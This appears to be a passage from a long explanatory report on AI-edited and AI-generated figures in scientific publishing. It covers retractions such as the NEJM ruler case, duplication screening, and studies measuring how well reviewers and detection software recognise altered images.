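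In the same article, Marc-Oliver Gewaltig, co-founder of an academic-writing consultancy, advises researchers to make their own graphs and only then ask AI to improve the appearance. That way, they will know what the figure should look like and can spend the time saved on checking it. His advice works best if the AI edits the plotting code, since an image model could change a bar in a correct chart. Gewaltig is more wary of tools that remove defects from images, because they tempt people to do more than necessary.

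Specialists are cautious about restyling for research papers. In *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 visualisation experts and scientists about changes to 3D scientific visualisations. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated AI-enhanced versions at 2.21 for social media but only 0.96 for research papers. They also rated every type of change as less acceptable when AI made it than when a person did, even though the pictures were identical.

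Their views on particular changes were less predictable. When a person made the change, smoothing the data scored 3.27 out of 5, almost as high as moving the camera, while removing a feature scored 1.62. But smoothing can also remove small features.

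## What have readers and journal checks found so far?

Readers have caught AI-made figures with obvious mistakes, and software has caught images that authors reused. Neither readers nor software is likely to catch a figure that an AI tool has cleaned up convincingly. In one similar published case, the authors used AI to tidy a real clinical photograph, but the tool left obvious damage.

### A ruler in the *New England Journal of Medicine*

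*Bronchial Casts from Inhalation of Forest-Fire Smoke* (Wang and Mu, 2026) described an 87-year-old man with lung damage from a forest fire. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the short report on 18 April in its series Images in Clinical Medicine. The photograph showed black casts (plugs that take the shape of the branching tubes they fill) from the man's airways, with a tape measure along the top for scale.

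The picture attracted news coverage, and somebody soon pointed out on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, that the numbers on the tape made no sense. The scale seemed to start at 30 or 40, and the legible numbers between those two marks were 1, 3, 4 and 9. Xiangdong Mu, one of the two authors, replied that they had not positioned the tape properly during the emergency and had later straightened it in the image. Mu called the odd numbering "an unintended artifact", apologised for not disclosing the edit and said it had not changed anything clinically important.

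The retraction notice followed on 29 April, eleven days after publication. In it, the authors said they hadn't known the journal's policies on image manipulation and had used an AI tool "to move the ruler to the top of the image." In a note, the editor reminded authors to disclose any use of AI tools and any change to an image.

According to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026), Mu said the aim was to make the image "neater and more readable". In *New England Journal of Medicine Retracts Paper Because Photo of Patient's Insides*, Tangermann quotes the authors as telling the news site Futurism that they wanted it to be "more aesthetic and visually readable". They also insisted that the ruler was not AI-generated, that its scale was accurate and that the numbers were out of order only because of the change of position. They argued that they could easily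 have used AI to correct the numbers but had left them alone to keep the data authentic.

This can't be quite right, though the authors may well believe it. When someone moves or rotates part of a picture in conventional software, any digits in it keep their order. If the ruler's digits come out scrambled, the tool must have redrawn at least part of the ruler.

The damage to the ruler matters more than damage to a decorative part of the picture would, because the ruler was there to show the size of the casts. If the tool had drawn the centimetre marks 10% too close together, a 10 cm cast would appear to measure about 11 cm, and readers would have no reason to doubt that measurement if the ruler's numbers were in order. Nobody has reported whether the spacing changed.

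Some people also questioned the rest of the photograph. Tangermann reports that social media users thought it showed too many segments of lung, and a commenter on Retraction Watch doubted that doctors could remove such intact casts from a living patient. Another commenter pointed out that some phone cameras alter pictures automatically. These are guesses by people who had seen only the published version. The authors said they had sent their original images to the journal but declined to share them with Tangermann. Gizmodo's *Black gunk found in mans lungs exposes an even darker side* (2026) notes that neither the journal nor the authors have indicated that the clinical findings were inaccurate.

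The case documents an undisclosed cosmetic edit, but it does not show that preference tuning caused the error. The authors themselves wanted a more attractive picture, and replacing a crooked ruler with a scrambled one did not make it more attractive. The retraction notice doesn't name the tool, so outsiders can't look up how its developer trained it. Any editing tool that redraws a whole picture can garble small digits, with or without preference tuning. To test whether tuning caused the error, someone would have to give the original photograph and the same instruction to tuned and untuned versions of one model.

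### Would a correction have been enough?

Retractions are rare at this journal. The previous one was in 2020, for research on Covid-19 treatments that relied on data from the company Surgisphere. One commenter on Retraction Watch thought Wang and Mu had made an honest mistake, and wondered whether a correction with the unmodified photograph would have been more proportionate.

Guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, gives this view some support. It suggests that retraction may be inappropriate if a correction would fix the problem and leave the main results and conclusions largely unaffected. Gustavo Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, also saw nothing wrong with AI editing as such. In *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research*, he wrote that the problem is AI use that authors fail to disclose or document properly.

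But another commenter asked how anyone could trust the rest of the image if the authors had let AI change the scale. The objection is serious because the photograph was most of the report's evidence. A longer paper might have had other experiments that supported the same conclusion.

*A call to end the impact on conclusions test for retraction* (2026), a guest post on Retraction Watch, objects that COPE's test lets authors correct their methods or data as often as they like, provided the conclusions still hold. Mu's defence on PubPeer, that the clinical conclusions "remain fully valid and intact", appeals to the same test.

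If the original photograph matches the authors' account, a correction would probably have served readers better. Printing the two versions side by side would have shown what the tool changed, including whether it altered the casts. With the retraction, readers know not to rely on the picture, but they still don't know what was changed. If the originals were missing or showed further changes, retraction would clearly have been right. The authors requested the retraction, although they told Tangermann that they had drafted their statement following the journal's suggestions.

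### A rat, a bicycle and invented words

The other well-known retractions involve illustrations that authors generated from scratch. On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review of stem cells in rat testes. One figure showed a rat with four testes and a penis larger than the rest of its body. The figure correctly labelled the animal "rat", according to VentureBeat's *Science journal retracts peer reviewed article containing AI generated nonsensical images* (2024), but Dementia Researcher reports that the labels also included "sserotgomar cells".

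Researchers on the social media site X noticed the AI-generated figures almost immediately, and the journal retracted the paper three days after publication. Yirka (2024), in *AI-generated disproportioned rat genitalia makes its way into peer-reviewed journal*, credits readers with alerting the editors. In the retraction notice, quoted in *Peer-reviewed article retracted for AI images*, the journal cited concerns about the nature of the article's "AI-generated figures" and concluded that the article did not meet its standards of editorial and scientific rigour.

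Gizmodo reports that the authors disclosed in the paper that they had made the images with Midjourney, a popular image generator. According to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*, the journal said that the authors never responded to a reviewer's request to revise the figures. A US reviewer reportedly said they had assessed only the science and that the decision about the figure belonged to the publisher. The figure may therefore have been published, despite its obvious faults, because nobody took responsibility for it.

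A similar failure occurred at *Scientific Reports*, a Nature Portfolio journal. On 19 November 2025 it published a paper on using AI to help diagnose autism. The first figure contained a bicycle, a parent who seemed to merge with a slab of concrete, and the phrase "Factor Fexcectorn". In *More AI garbage*, the blogger telescoper also spotted the words "frymblal" and "runctitional" and a pair of legs passing through a table.

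Several people on PubPeer raised concerns about the figure, the data and the description of the AI model, and the figure spread on social media. The journal's editor-in-chief, Rafal Marszalek, told the newsletter nobreakthroughs that two independent reviewers had supported acceptance after two rounds of review. He blamed human error and said the journal was retracting the paper over its methodology as well as the figure, as *Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town* reports. The withdrawal note on the paper's preprint, *WITHDRAWN* (2025), confirms that the journal retracted the paper in December.

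Nan Li, who studies science communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, counts two retractions in 2024 over AI-generated figures with biologically impossible structures (*Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, 2026). Li doesn't name the papers, but the one with the rat figure is presumably among them.

The rat and the bicycle show that conspicuous errors can get past peer review, so it is hard to assume that reviewers would catch subtle ones. Both were explanatory images, so they aren't evidence of AI altering data. Garbled text or numbers helped to expose the rat, the bicycle and the ruler. Readers would often lack this clue in a western blot or micrograph, which usually has no writing in it until the authors add labels.

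### How software finds a reused image

Journals increasingly use duplication screening, which searches for the same image content within a paper or across papers. Commercial products differ, and some use neural networks for part of the work, but a standard method from computer vision goes like this:

1. The software divides each figure into panels, so that it can compare one blot or micrograph at a time.
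2. In each panel it finds distinctive points, such as the corner of a band or the edge of a cell, and describes the pattern of light and dark around each point as a list of numbers.
3. It looks for similar lists elsewhere in the paper and in a database of published images.
4. It checks whether the matching points have the same arrangement in both places, after allowing for a shift, a rotation or a change of size.
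5. A person examines the suspected matches.

The lists have to stay the same when somebody adjusts the image. The software handles rotation by measuring directions relative to the strongest edge near each point instead of the top of the page. It can find mirror images by searching again with a flipped copy.

The software handles contrast changes differently, by scaling every list to the same overall length. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 80, 70 and 20, so the steps between them are −10 and −50. If an author multiplies the brightness by 1.2 and subtracts 10, the pixels become 86, 74 and 14, and the steps become −12 and −60. Subtracting 10 does not change the steps, and multiplying by 1.2 enlarges both in proportion, so the second is still five times the first. The scaling then cancels the multiplication. An adjustment strong enough to turn areas pure black or white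 can still prevent a match.

*Retraction* (2026), a notice published in *PLOS One* in October, concerns a paper on the compound resveratrol and bone cancer. In one figure, part of a blot, when rotated and flipped, appears to match a lane for a different protein in a different type of cell. Three other blots appear to match blots in an already retracted paper, where they supposedly show other proteins.

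Retraction Watch's *‘Electrophoresis porn’* (2026) reports that images from a 2019 study of erectile dysfunction in diabetic rats also appear in 23 unrelated papers. René Aquarius posted a compilation of the matching blots on PubPeer, and the *Journal of Cellular Biochemistry* has retracted the study.

Independent investigators also use such software. In March 2026, Paul Brookes of the University of Rochester used an AI tool for spotting duplicates to check the papers of a researcher whom the US Office of Research Integrity had recently sanctioned. The tool found the same image in a *Science Signaling* paper and an earlier *Scientific Reports* paper, according to Retraction Watch's *ORI sanction and news coverage prompts sleuthing, retraction*. Brookes reported the duplication and posted it on PubPeer the same day, and *Science Signaling* retracted its paper in July.

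These checks all depend on finding duplicated content. If an author hid the faint band in the made-up blot with the clone stamp, the software might match the copied patch with its source. A generative editor can fill the same space with new background that resembles the rest of the blot without repeating any of it. Bik made the same point in June 2026, in *How to Identify and Report AI-Generated Scientific Images*, about images that a model generates from scratch, which have no original and no duplicated parts for conventional screening to find.

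Screening software may still catch some AI edits. If an author uses an AI image tool to clean up a published blot, enough of the bands may survive for the software to match it to the original. The software could also find a match if the author published the untouched blot in another paper. But if an author cleans up a new blot and publishes it only once, the software has nothing to compare it with.

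### What the American Society for Microbiology found

Fifteen American Society for Microbiology (ASM) journals took part in a year-long trial of Imagetwin, a commercial tool that screens for duplicated images. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from March 2023 to March 2024. ASM already had specialists who checked accepted manuscripts for splicing and selective editing, but they had no accurate way to look for duplicates unless somebody raised a concern.

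During the trial, a specialist inspected each match that Imagetwin found and then tested it with Photoshop's Difference mode, which overlays two images and subtracts their colour values, so identical pixels turn black. ASM contacted authors about a duplicate only if it passed all three stages. This reduced false alarms but may have excluded some real duplicates.

The trial and the routine checks together raised concerns about 410 manuscripts. Chaturvedi and colleagues use two different totals, and the rates depend heavily on which one is appropriate:

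| Concern | Manuscripts | Share of 2,627 | Share of 6,416 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated images | 248 | 9.4% | 3.9% |
| Unacknowledged splicing | 125 | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Uneven enhancement | 37 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| All concerns | 410 | 15.6% | 6.4% |

The reported rate of image duplication in the ASM trial is 3.9%, or 248 of 6,416 accepted manuscripts. But the paper also gives 2,627 as the number of accepted manuscripts screened during the trial. ASM accepts about 6,300 manuscripts in an average year, so 6,416 is probably the number accepted during the trial and 2,627 the number with images suitable for screening. In that case, 9.4% (248 of 2,627) is the better estimate of how often screened manuscripts contained duplicated images.

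The choice affects one of their conclusions. They infer that duplication has not become more common, at least in their journals, because 3.9% is close to the 3.8% in Bik's 2016 survey. But that survey covered only papers containing the term "Western blot", most of which would have had images to inspect, so the 9.4% may be the fairer comparison. Even the higher figure wouldn't prove that authors have become more careless, because software can find matches that a person would miss and ASM was examining manuscripts before anyone had corrected them.

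Most duplicates had innocent explanations. Authors had left a placeholder image in a figure, mislabelled a folder or reused the picture of a control sample without saying so. About 5% of the duplicates came from previously published articles. Authors could usually fix the problem by supplying the right image or explaining the reuse in the legend.

Twelve manuscripts needed a wider discussion among editors. The journals asked for repeat experiments for three, allowed another three to use data from replicate experiments, and withdrew acceptance from the other six because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or could not produce the original data.

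The 37 cases of uneven enhancement are the closest these results come to a count of beautification. Chaturvedi and colleagues define this as changes to only part of an image, which would include brightening one band or cleaning one patch of background. But 37 is not a count of AI edits, and they don't report how many of the changes hid something or why authors made them. The specialists were also looking for traces of ordinary editing, which a smooth AI edit might not leave. The *Journal of Cell Biology*'s estimate of 25% for inappropriate manipulation suggests that 1.4% could be low even for conventional editing.

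Imagetwin could also find duplicates only in photographs, micrographs and blots at the time, not in graphs, sketches or line drawings. If an image model had redrawn a bar in a plot too tall, Imagetwin would have missed it.

Screening is still worthwhile for the problems it does find. ASM's staff spent an average of 1.5 hours resolving a concern before publication, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. A typical duplication case took about 14 emails, and the most complicated took 42. After the trial, ASM moved the check to the revision stage so that editors could deal with problems before accepting a paper. *Science* has adopted a similar tool called Proofig. Chaturvedi and colleagues judged that AI-image detectors, which try to recognise generated or altered images directly, were not yet consistently reliable.

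### Why a clean edit appears in neither count

Readers detect edited figures by noticing visible mistakes, such as a garbled ruler, and programs detect them by finding duplicate images. Both methods can miss a successfully beautified figure, which has no visible mistake and may have no duplicate. The known cases are therefore an unrepresentative sample, and we can infer very little from their number about how many edited figures journals have published.

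Two invented situations show how little. Suppose readers report every AI-edited figure that has a visible error, and no others:

| | Few edits with a poor tool | Many edits with a good tool |
|---|---|---|
| AI-edited figures published | 20 | 1,000 |
| Share with a visible error | 50% | 1% |
| Cases that readers report | 10 | 10 |
| Edited figures that nobody reports | 10 | 990 |

Both tools lead to ten known cases, but the better one leads to 99 times as many unreported ones. If the better tool then improved until only 0.2% of its edits had visible errors, authors could publish three times as many edited figures and readers would report only six. A fall in reported cases could therefore mean either that researchers had stopped using AI on figures or that the tools were making fewer visible errors.

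The sample is also less representative because some figures get more attention than others. Many people looked closely at the airway casts because the picture was dramatic and the journal famous, and people shared the rat as a joke. A routine micrograph in a specialist journal may have only a few dozen careful readers, few of whom will be looking for signs of editing.

Li suspects that there are many more cases than those publicised, and worries most about believable pictures that subtly distort scientific details. Bik told *Nature* in 2026 that AI has improved so much since the rat that "we can no longer distinguish fake from real". They have good reason to be concerned, but the retractions can't confirm that many hidden cases exist, because the same few would have occurred if there were hardly any others.

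Disclosure statements reveal some AI use that caused no scandal. In *Can Metagenomic Analyses Be Used Effectively in Safe Food Production?*, Delikanli‐Kiyak, Yilmaz and Guldas state that they used tools such as ChatGPT's image module to generate five figures for their revised review article. They wanted to improve "visual clarity and academic quality" after feedback from reviewers. So peer review can encourage this kind of polishing as well as fail to notice it.

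In the figure-preparation statement of *The rise of state-centric biophysics*, the authors say they generated visual elements with OpenAI's image models, assembled the figures themselves and then enlarged them with Topaz Gigapixel AI, a commercial program for increasing image resolution. They name the software versions and say they checked the scientific content.

Both papers used AI for explanatory images and disclosed it, so neither is an example of hidden changes to data. But they show that researchers now use image generators and AI enlargement to prepare published figures. Searching many papers for such disclosures could show how common disclosed use is, but it would miss authors who, like Wang and Mu, did not mention their edit.

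## Can expert reviewers or detection software recognise an AI-altered image?

In the most direct test so far, expert reviewers did no better than chance, and the best of three general-purpose detectors did only moderately well. Software trained on scientific images can do much better, at least on the kinds of forgery in its training data. But the tests used wholly invented images or deliberate forgeries, and none measured how often people or programs recognise a figure that an author has merely cleaned up.

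### Reviewers and reversed results

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, collected 52 authentic images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, and the others showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. Each had an altered counterpart, made with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, that kept the original's look but reversed its apparent result.

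The 24 reviewers were PhD-level researchers with more than five years' experience in urology, oncology or molecular biology. All of them reviewed manuscripts and knew these kinds of image well. Luo and colleagues gave them no forensic training, to imitate ordinary peer review.

Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, defines sensitivity as the proportion of AI images that a detector correctly identifies, and specificity as the proportion of authentic images that it correctly identifies. Luo's reviewers averaged 38.5% sensitivity and 61.5% specificity, with an overall accuracy of 50.5%.

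A specificity of 61.5% means that the reviewers wrongly suspected 38.5% of the authentic images. They suspected the same share of the altered images, so their suspicions did not help identify which images were altered. If journals relied on such judgments, they would question more than a third of authentic figures and still miss most of the altered ones.

Luo and colleagues also tried three commercial detectors designed mainly for everyday pictures. They measured performance by AUC, here the chance that an altered image gets a higher AI score than an authentic one:

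| Detector | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 0.790 | 0.695–0.885 |
| Is It AI | 0.733 | 0.645–0.821 |
| Illuminarty | 0.485 | 0.372–0.598 |

The difference between the top two was not statistically significant, and Illuminarty did no better than chance. Even AI or Not would rate the authentic image as more suspicious in about one in five comparisons.

These results apply only to successful forgeries, because Luo and colleagues discarded the failures. The results show that an AI tool can produce altered images that experts don't recognise, but not how often it does. The sample was small and covered only two kinds of image. Each reviewer judged many images, so the answers were not independent, and Luo and colleagues therefore treat the reviewers' scores as descriptive.

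Every forgery also reversed a result, a much more drastic change than beautification. A lightly cleaned figure could be harder to recognise. Luo and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for biological inconsistencies, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grows impossibly fast. Erasing a faint band from a blot need not create one. But an author who only wants a neater figure may publish a clumsy edit without noticing, as happened with the scrambled ruler in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

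### What experts notice

Scientists have had similar trouble with invented microscope images. *The rising danger of AI-generated images in nanomaterials science*, a 2025 comment in *Nature Nanotechnology* by Davydiuk, Krieg and colleagues, presented AI-generated pictures of nanomaterials, whose structures measure billionths of a metre. Some showed imaginary materials, such as "nano-cheetos", which resembled a puffed corn snack.

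The team surveyed 250 scientists using six pairs of real and fake images. Participants saw either the real image or the AI version and answered "real", "fake" or "unsure", according to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter (2025), a Hamburg research cluster that includes one of the team. The scientists couldn't tell most of the fakes from real images. The survey tested fabricated images, though, and a retouched recording might give different clues.

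The team's advice applies more directly to beautification. Quinn Besford, who leads the Dresden group where the work began, told Chemistry World that "the community needs to get back to appreciating dirt." Besford said a few stray nanoparticles don't invalidate a conclusion about nanoparticle chains. If reviewers expect perfect images, authors have a reason to remove such blemishes, and an unnaturally clean picture won't look suspicious. The team also wants researchers to say when they have polished an image for social media.

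Peer reviewers may not be looking for altered images. *Nature Nanotechnology* doesn't ask its reviewers to examine data for possible manipulation, according to *Nanomaterials research in the age of AI-generated images* (2025), an editorial accompanying the comment. Luo's reviewers had that task and still failed. However, real peer reviewers have the rest of the paper and might notice that a figure contradicts the text or another experiment.

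Knowledge of the subject helps with some fakes but not others. In Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAN-Blot*, two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher with experience of misconduct investigations inspected synthetic blots from several generators. Nine image-processing engineers with no expertise in western blots did the same. The table shows the share of synthetic blots that each group failed to identify:

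| Generator | Three experts | Nine engineers |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-Blot | 81.3% | 88.2% |
| StyleGAN2-JS | 74.0% | 57.0% |
| CycleGAN | 10.0% | 22.0% |
| ControlNet | 9.6% | 47.5% |

Shao and colleagues built GAN-Blot to make realistic blots for testing forensic software. The engineers recognised more of the StyleGAN2-JS images, perhaps because they knew the digital flaws such generators leave. The experts did far better with the ControlNet images, whose bands and lanes were often biologically implausible.

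The experts considered only 56% of the GAN-Blot images plausible in both bands and background, so they must have noticed something odd in some images they didn't identify as synthetic. Their caution about calling these images synthetic is reasonable, because real blots can look odd too. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the experts wrongly suspected authentic blots, which makes these results hard to compare with Luo's.

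Seniority may not help either. In *When expertise fails*, a small study of dermatologists, eight of nine trainees recognised an AI-generated photograph of the skin condition vitiligo, compared with eight of 22 experienced doctors. But the test contained only one fake and three real photographs, so the result may depend on a peculiarity of that fake.

### How an AI-image detector works

Developers usually build a detector by training a neural network on large collections of real and AI-generated images. The network learns which features separate the two groups and gives each new image a score. The software flags images that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI images but also flags more authentic ones.

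*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several features that detectors use. Some detectors examine the relationship between neighbouring pixels, because many generators work on a small grid and enlarge it to make the final picture, which can leave regularities that a camera would not produce. Others separate the image into coarse and fine patterns and look for unusual amounts of particular patterns. Some use features from a large model trained to match images with text.

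Software may recognise an AI-altered image that looks convincing, because the traces of how somebody made the image can be invisible to the eye. But these traces don't show whether the image's content is true.

Western blots are particularly difficult to check. Gosselin points out that a tightly cropped, low-resolution picture of dark bands on a pale background gives software little to analyse. Shao and colleagues add that faint bands, smooth backgrounds and blurred edges all occur in authentic blots. A detector trained mainly on everyday photographs may mistake these features for signs of AI.

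### Unfamiliar generators and compressed files

Hu and colleagues tested nine detectors on scientific figures. They collected 72,965 real figures and used GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro to generate 150,807 imitations, including illustrations, overview diagrams and figures of experimental results. Before any additional training, the detectors correctly classified between 89% and 100% of the real figures, but none detected more than 15.3% of the AI-generated ones.

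A detector's average accuracy can hide a failure to recognise fakes. Hu and colleagues rank a detector called LGrad first, with an average accuracy of 53.68%, though a program that labelled every figure real would average 50%. LGrad classified 98.9% of the real figures correctly but recognised only 8.5% of the fakes.

Training the detectors on scientific figures helped enormously, but mainly with the generators that the training covered. These are the results for Effort, which did best overall after training on both:

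| AI figures used in training | Real figures correct | GPT figures recognised | Nano Banana figures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana only | 99.7% | 28.4% | 97.6% |
| GPT only | 99.9% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Both | 98.3% | 95.8% | 92.6% |

The detector Effort averaged 95.6% when its training data included images from both generators. So software can recognise AI-generated scientific figures very well when it has been trained on images from the tools that made them. But a journal can't know which tool an author used, and new image models appear every few months. A detector that works well one year may miss most images from the next year's tools unless its developer keeps retraining it.

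Compression can also remove the traces that a detector relies on. JPEG represents small blocks of an image as mixtures of coarse and fine patterns and rounds off the strength of each. It usually rounds the finest patterns most heavily, because people hardly notice them. The traces may be among these patterns, so they can disappear while the picture looks the same.

The detector Effort's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 71.6% after mild JPEG compression (a quality setting of 95 out of 100). Another detector, NPR, was more robust, falling from 94.0% to 87.4% at the same setting and to 75.9% at a setting of 30. Adding heavy random noise reduced its accuracy to 50.5%. Hu and colleagues trained the detectors only on clean images, so including compressed images in the training might reduce these losses. Still, authors and publishers often convert, resize and compress figures, so the published PDF may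 contain much less of the information a detector uses than the submitted file does.

### Images that AI has only partly changed

Hu and colleagues' fakes were entirely AI-generated, whereas beautification may alter only a small part of an authentic image. For example, if an author erases a faint band of 400 pixels from a blot measuring 800 by 600 pixels, the change covers 0.08% of the image. A detector that gives one score to the whole image could easily miss this change, especially if it shrinks the image first.

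If the author uses an editor that redraws the whole picture, the software may find traces of AI editing throughout the image. These would show that an AI tool had processed the file, but not that a band was missing. If the author then pastes the original pixels back outside the edited patch, most of the traces will disappear, but the band will still be missing.

*AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 8,210 forged academic images from 25 generators, including micrographs, medical scans and charts. About a third of the forgeries altered only part of an authentic image. The researchers discarded 29% of the AI-generated images because of poor quality, so this test also over-represents convincing forgeries.

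The detector AIDE had the highest accuracy at separating authentic from forged images, 79.5%. But its macro-F1 score, which gives both groups equal weight regardless of size, was only 44.7 out of 100. If four-fifths of the test images belonged to one group, a program that assigned every image to that group would have an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 44, so AIDE may have done little more than this. Another detector, DDA, was better balanced, with an accuracy of 74.2% and a macro-F1 of 67.1.

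Finding the edited area was harder still. Zhang and colleagues took the overlap between the area a detector marked and the area that had changed, and divided it by the total area covered by either. FakeShield, the better of the two specialised tools that could mark individual pixels, scored 30.1%. A tool that marked an area of the correct size and scored 30% would have missed more than half of the edit.

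People also took part, and were right 44.2% of the time when asked whether an image was entirely forged, partly forged or authentic, with "not sure" as a fourth option. GPT-4.1, a general AI model that can interpret images, was right 66.3% of the time. People did better, at 76.1%, when asked whether AI had generated or altered any text in the image, although the best model reached 84.7%. This fits the published cases, in which garbled words and numbers helped expose the edits. The general models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

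### Why most flags can be wrong

Gosselin tested three free detectors on 48 blots that ChatGPT generated in 2024 and 48 authentic blots from papers published in 2015, all with four lanes. One of them, Is It AI, recognised 46 of the fakes, a sensitivity of 0.958, but it also flagged 22 of the authentic blots, a specificity of only 0.542.

A journal would probably receive far fewer altered images than authentic ones, and this makes a poor specificity much more damaging. Nobody knows the true proportion. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 submitted images are altered:

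- The detector catches 0.958 × 20 ≈ 19 altered images.
- It wrongly flags (1 − 0.542) × 980 ≈ 449 authentic images.
- The share of its flags that are right is 19 / (19 + 449) ≈ 4%.

An editor who treated every flag as proof would therefore be wrong about 24 times out of 25. The detector still has some use, because an unflagged image would be authentic about 99.8% of the time, compared with 98% before the test. But staff would have to investigate 468 flagged images to find 19 altered ones.

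The same calculation gives very different results for other checks. The table applies each check's reported sensitivity and specificity to these 1,000 images. The comparison is rough because the rates come from tests on different fakes.

| Check | Altered images caught, of 20 | Authentic images flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI (Gosselin) | 19 | 449 | 4.1% |
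| Illuminarty (Gosselin) | 14 | 572 | 2.4% |
| Hive Moderation (Gosselin) | 4 | 123 | 3.0% |
| Expert reviewers (Luo and colleagues) | 8 | 377 | 2.0% |

Of the images the reviewers flagged, 2.0% were altered, the same share as in the whole set, so an editor could do as well by choosing images at random.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the proportion of images that were altered. If 200 of the 1,000 images were altered, Is It AI would catch 192 and wrongly flag 367, so about 34% of its flags would be correct. Gosselin therefore suggests using detectors only on papers that have already aroused suspicion, much as doctors reserve some tests for patients with symptoms.

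A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms. Gosselin flagged images that scored above 50%, and a higher threshold would have wrongly flagged fewer authentic images but missed more fakes. If 20 of 1,000 images were altered and a detector caught 19 of them, it could wrongly flag only about two of the 980 authentic images for 90% of its flags to be right. That would require a specificity of about 99.8%.

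Cropping had a similar effect. When Gosselin trimmed the same blots from four lanes to two, Is It AI's sensitivity fell to 0.583 and its specificity rose to 0.917. The software no longer flagged most of the authentic blots it had flagged before. An author might crop a blot for ordinary reasons and change the result without knowing it.

The detector Is It AI had an AUC of 0.903 in Gosselin's four-lane test and 0.733 in Luo's test. Luo and colleagues used a newer image model and started from real figures, while Gosselin's fakes were entirely synthetic. Either difference could explain the lower score, and so could changes to the detector or the kinds of image tested.

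### What specialised detectors achieve

Elisabeth Bik now uses Imagetwin and Proofig, which look for AI-generated images as well as duplicates. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (August 2026), Bik called them "very helpful" for scanning many papers but said that they "have trouble" with AI images. They sometimes miss a known AI image or flag it with low confidence, and they may flag low-contrast pictures from older papers, which are probably authentic. Bik also said that compression destroys detail in published images. She concluded that the tools "are not currently very reliable" for detecting AI images, though they might improve.

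The vendors' figures are far more encouraging. Proofig's *AI-Generated Image Detection* claims a true-positive rate of 97.68% for western blots and a false-positive rate of 0.0020% on 250,000 real images, which would be five false alarms. For micrographs, the company claims 95.41% and 0.0093%. If the blot figures held for the 1,000 images above, Proofig would catch nearly all 20 altered ones and almost never flag an authentic one, so more than 99% of its flags would be right.

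Proofig doesn't say how many AI images it used to measure the true-positive rate or which models generated them. Hu and colleagues' results show that a detector can recognise nearly every image from one generator and miss most images from another. Imagetwin claims "detection accuracy up to 99%" in a partnership announcement from Silverchair, a publishing-technology company, but the figure isn't specific to AI images. *What is Imagetwin?*, a hospital research-computing guide, warns that the software has a notable false-negative rate even for the types of image that suit it best.

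The few outside checks were small and went badly. Proofig missed the fake micrographs when Mike Rossner, now an image-integrity consultant, ran it on Davydiuk and colleagues' article. When Proofig's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, ran the program, it flagged one of the figures. Kolodkin-Gal told Chemistry World that the company aims for very few false positives, to avoid overwhelming editors and unfairly accusing authors, and accepts that it will miss some AI images. This choice is sensible given the base-rate calculation, but it means that an author can't use a clean Proofig report as proof that an image is authentic.

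Shao and colleagues submitted a set of GAN-Blot examples to the paid services of both Proofig and Imagetwin, and neither reported any AI-generated images. They describe this as a limited check. They tested six freely available detectors more thoroughly, and the table shows the share of each group of blots that the detectors flagged:

| Detector | 360 fakes that passed a human inspection | 1,640 randomly chosen fakes | 1,654 authentic published blots |
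|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 18.9% | 18.0% | 28.5% |
| RINE | 11.4% | 30.8% | 10.7% |
| UnivFD | 0.8% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| FatFormer | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| LNCLIP-DF | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| NPR | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |

The detector Effort flagged authentic blots more often than fake ones, although the same design reached 95.6% in Hu and colleagues' test after suitable training. RINE and UnivFD caught far fewer of the fakes that had passed human inspection than of the random ones. Choosing the most convincing forgeries can therefore make both detectors and people look less accurate, which is another reason to be careful with Luo's results.

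Detectors designed for western blots also performed poorly. Shao and colleagues tested 120 configurations of one such method. The median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 49.5%, and only four configurations exceeded 60%. A second blot-specific detector worked on its developers' own test images but gave GAN-Blot images scores close to those of real blots. GAN-Blot is a research system that few authors are likely to use, so these results show a weakness in the detectors but not how well they would detect an edit made with ChatGPT or Nano Banana.

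More positive evidence comes from Nandi and Natarajan (2026), in *Rescind*. They trained a detector called Integscan on several hundred thousand forged blots, micrographs, photographs and flow-cytometry plots. It marks the altered part of an image instead of only giving an overall score. They first tested it on duplications in published papers from Bik's 2016 survey, and measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

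| Task | Integscan | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|
| Finding duplication within an image | 0.793 | 0.569 |
| Finding duplication between images | 0.776 | 0.438 |

These scores concern copied content, which a generative edit may not contain. But Nandi and Natarajan also tested Integscan on forgeries that an AI model had made by duplicating, splicing or removing parts of real images. Of the material Integscan flagged, 79.8% had been altered (precision), and it found 78.1% of all the altered material (recall). The forgeries included erased bands and cells, so this test is the closest of these to the case of the missing faint band.

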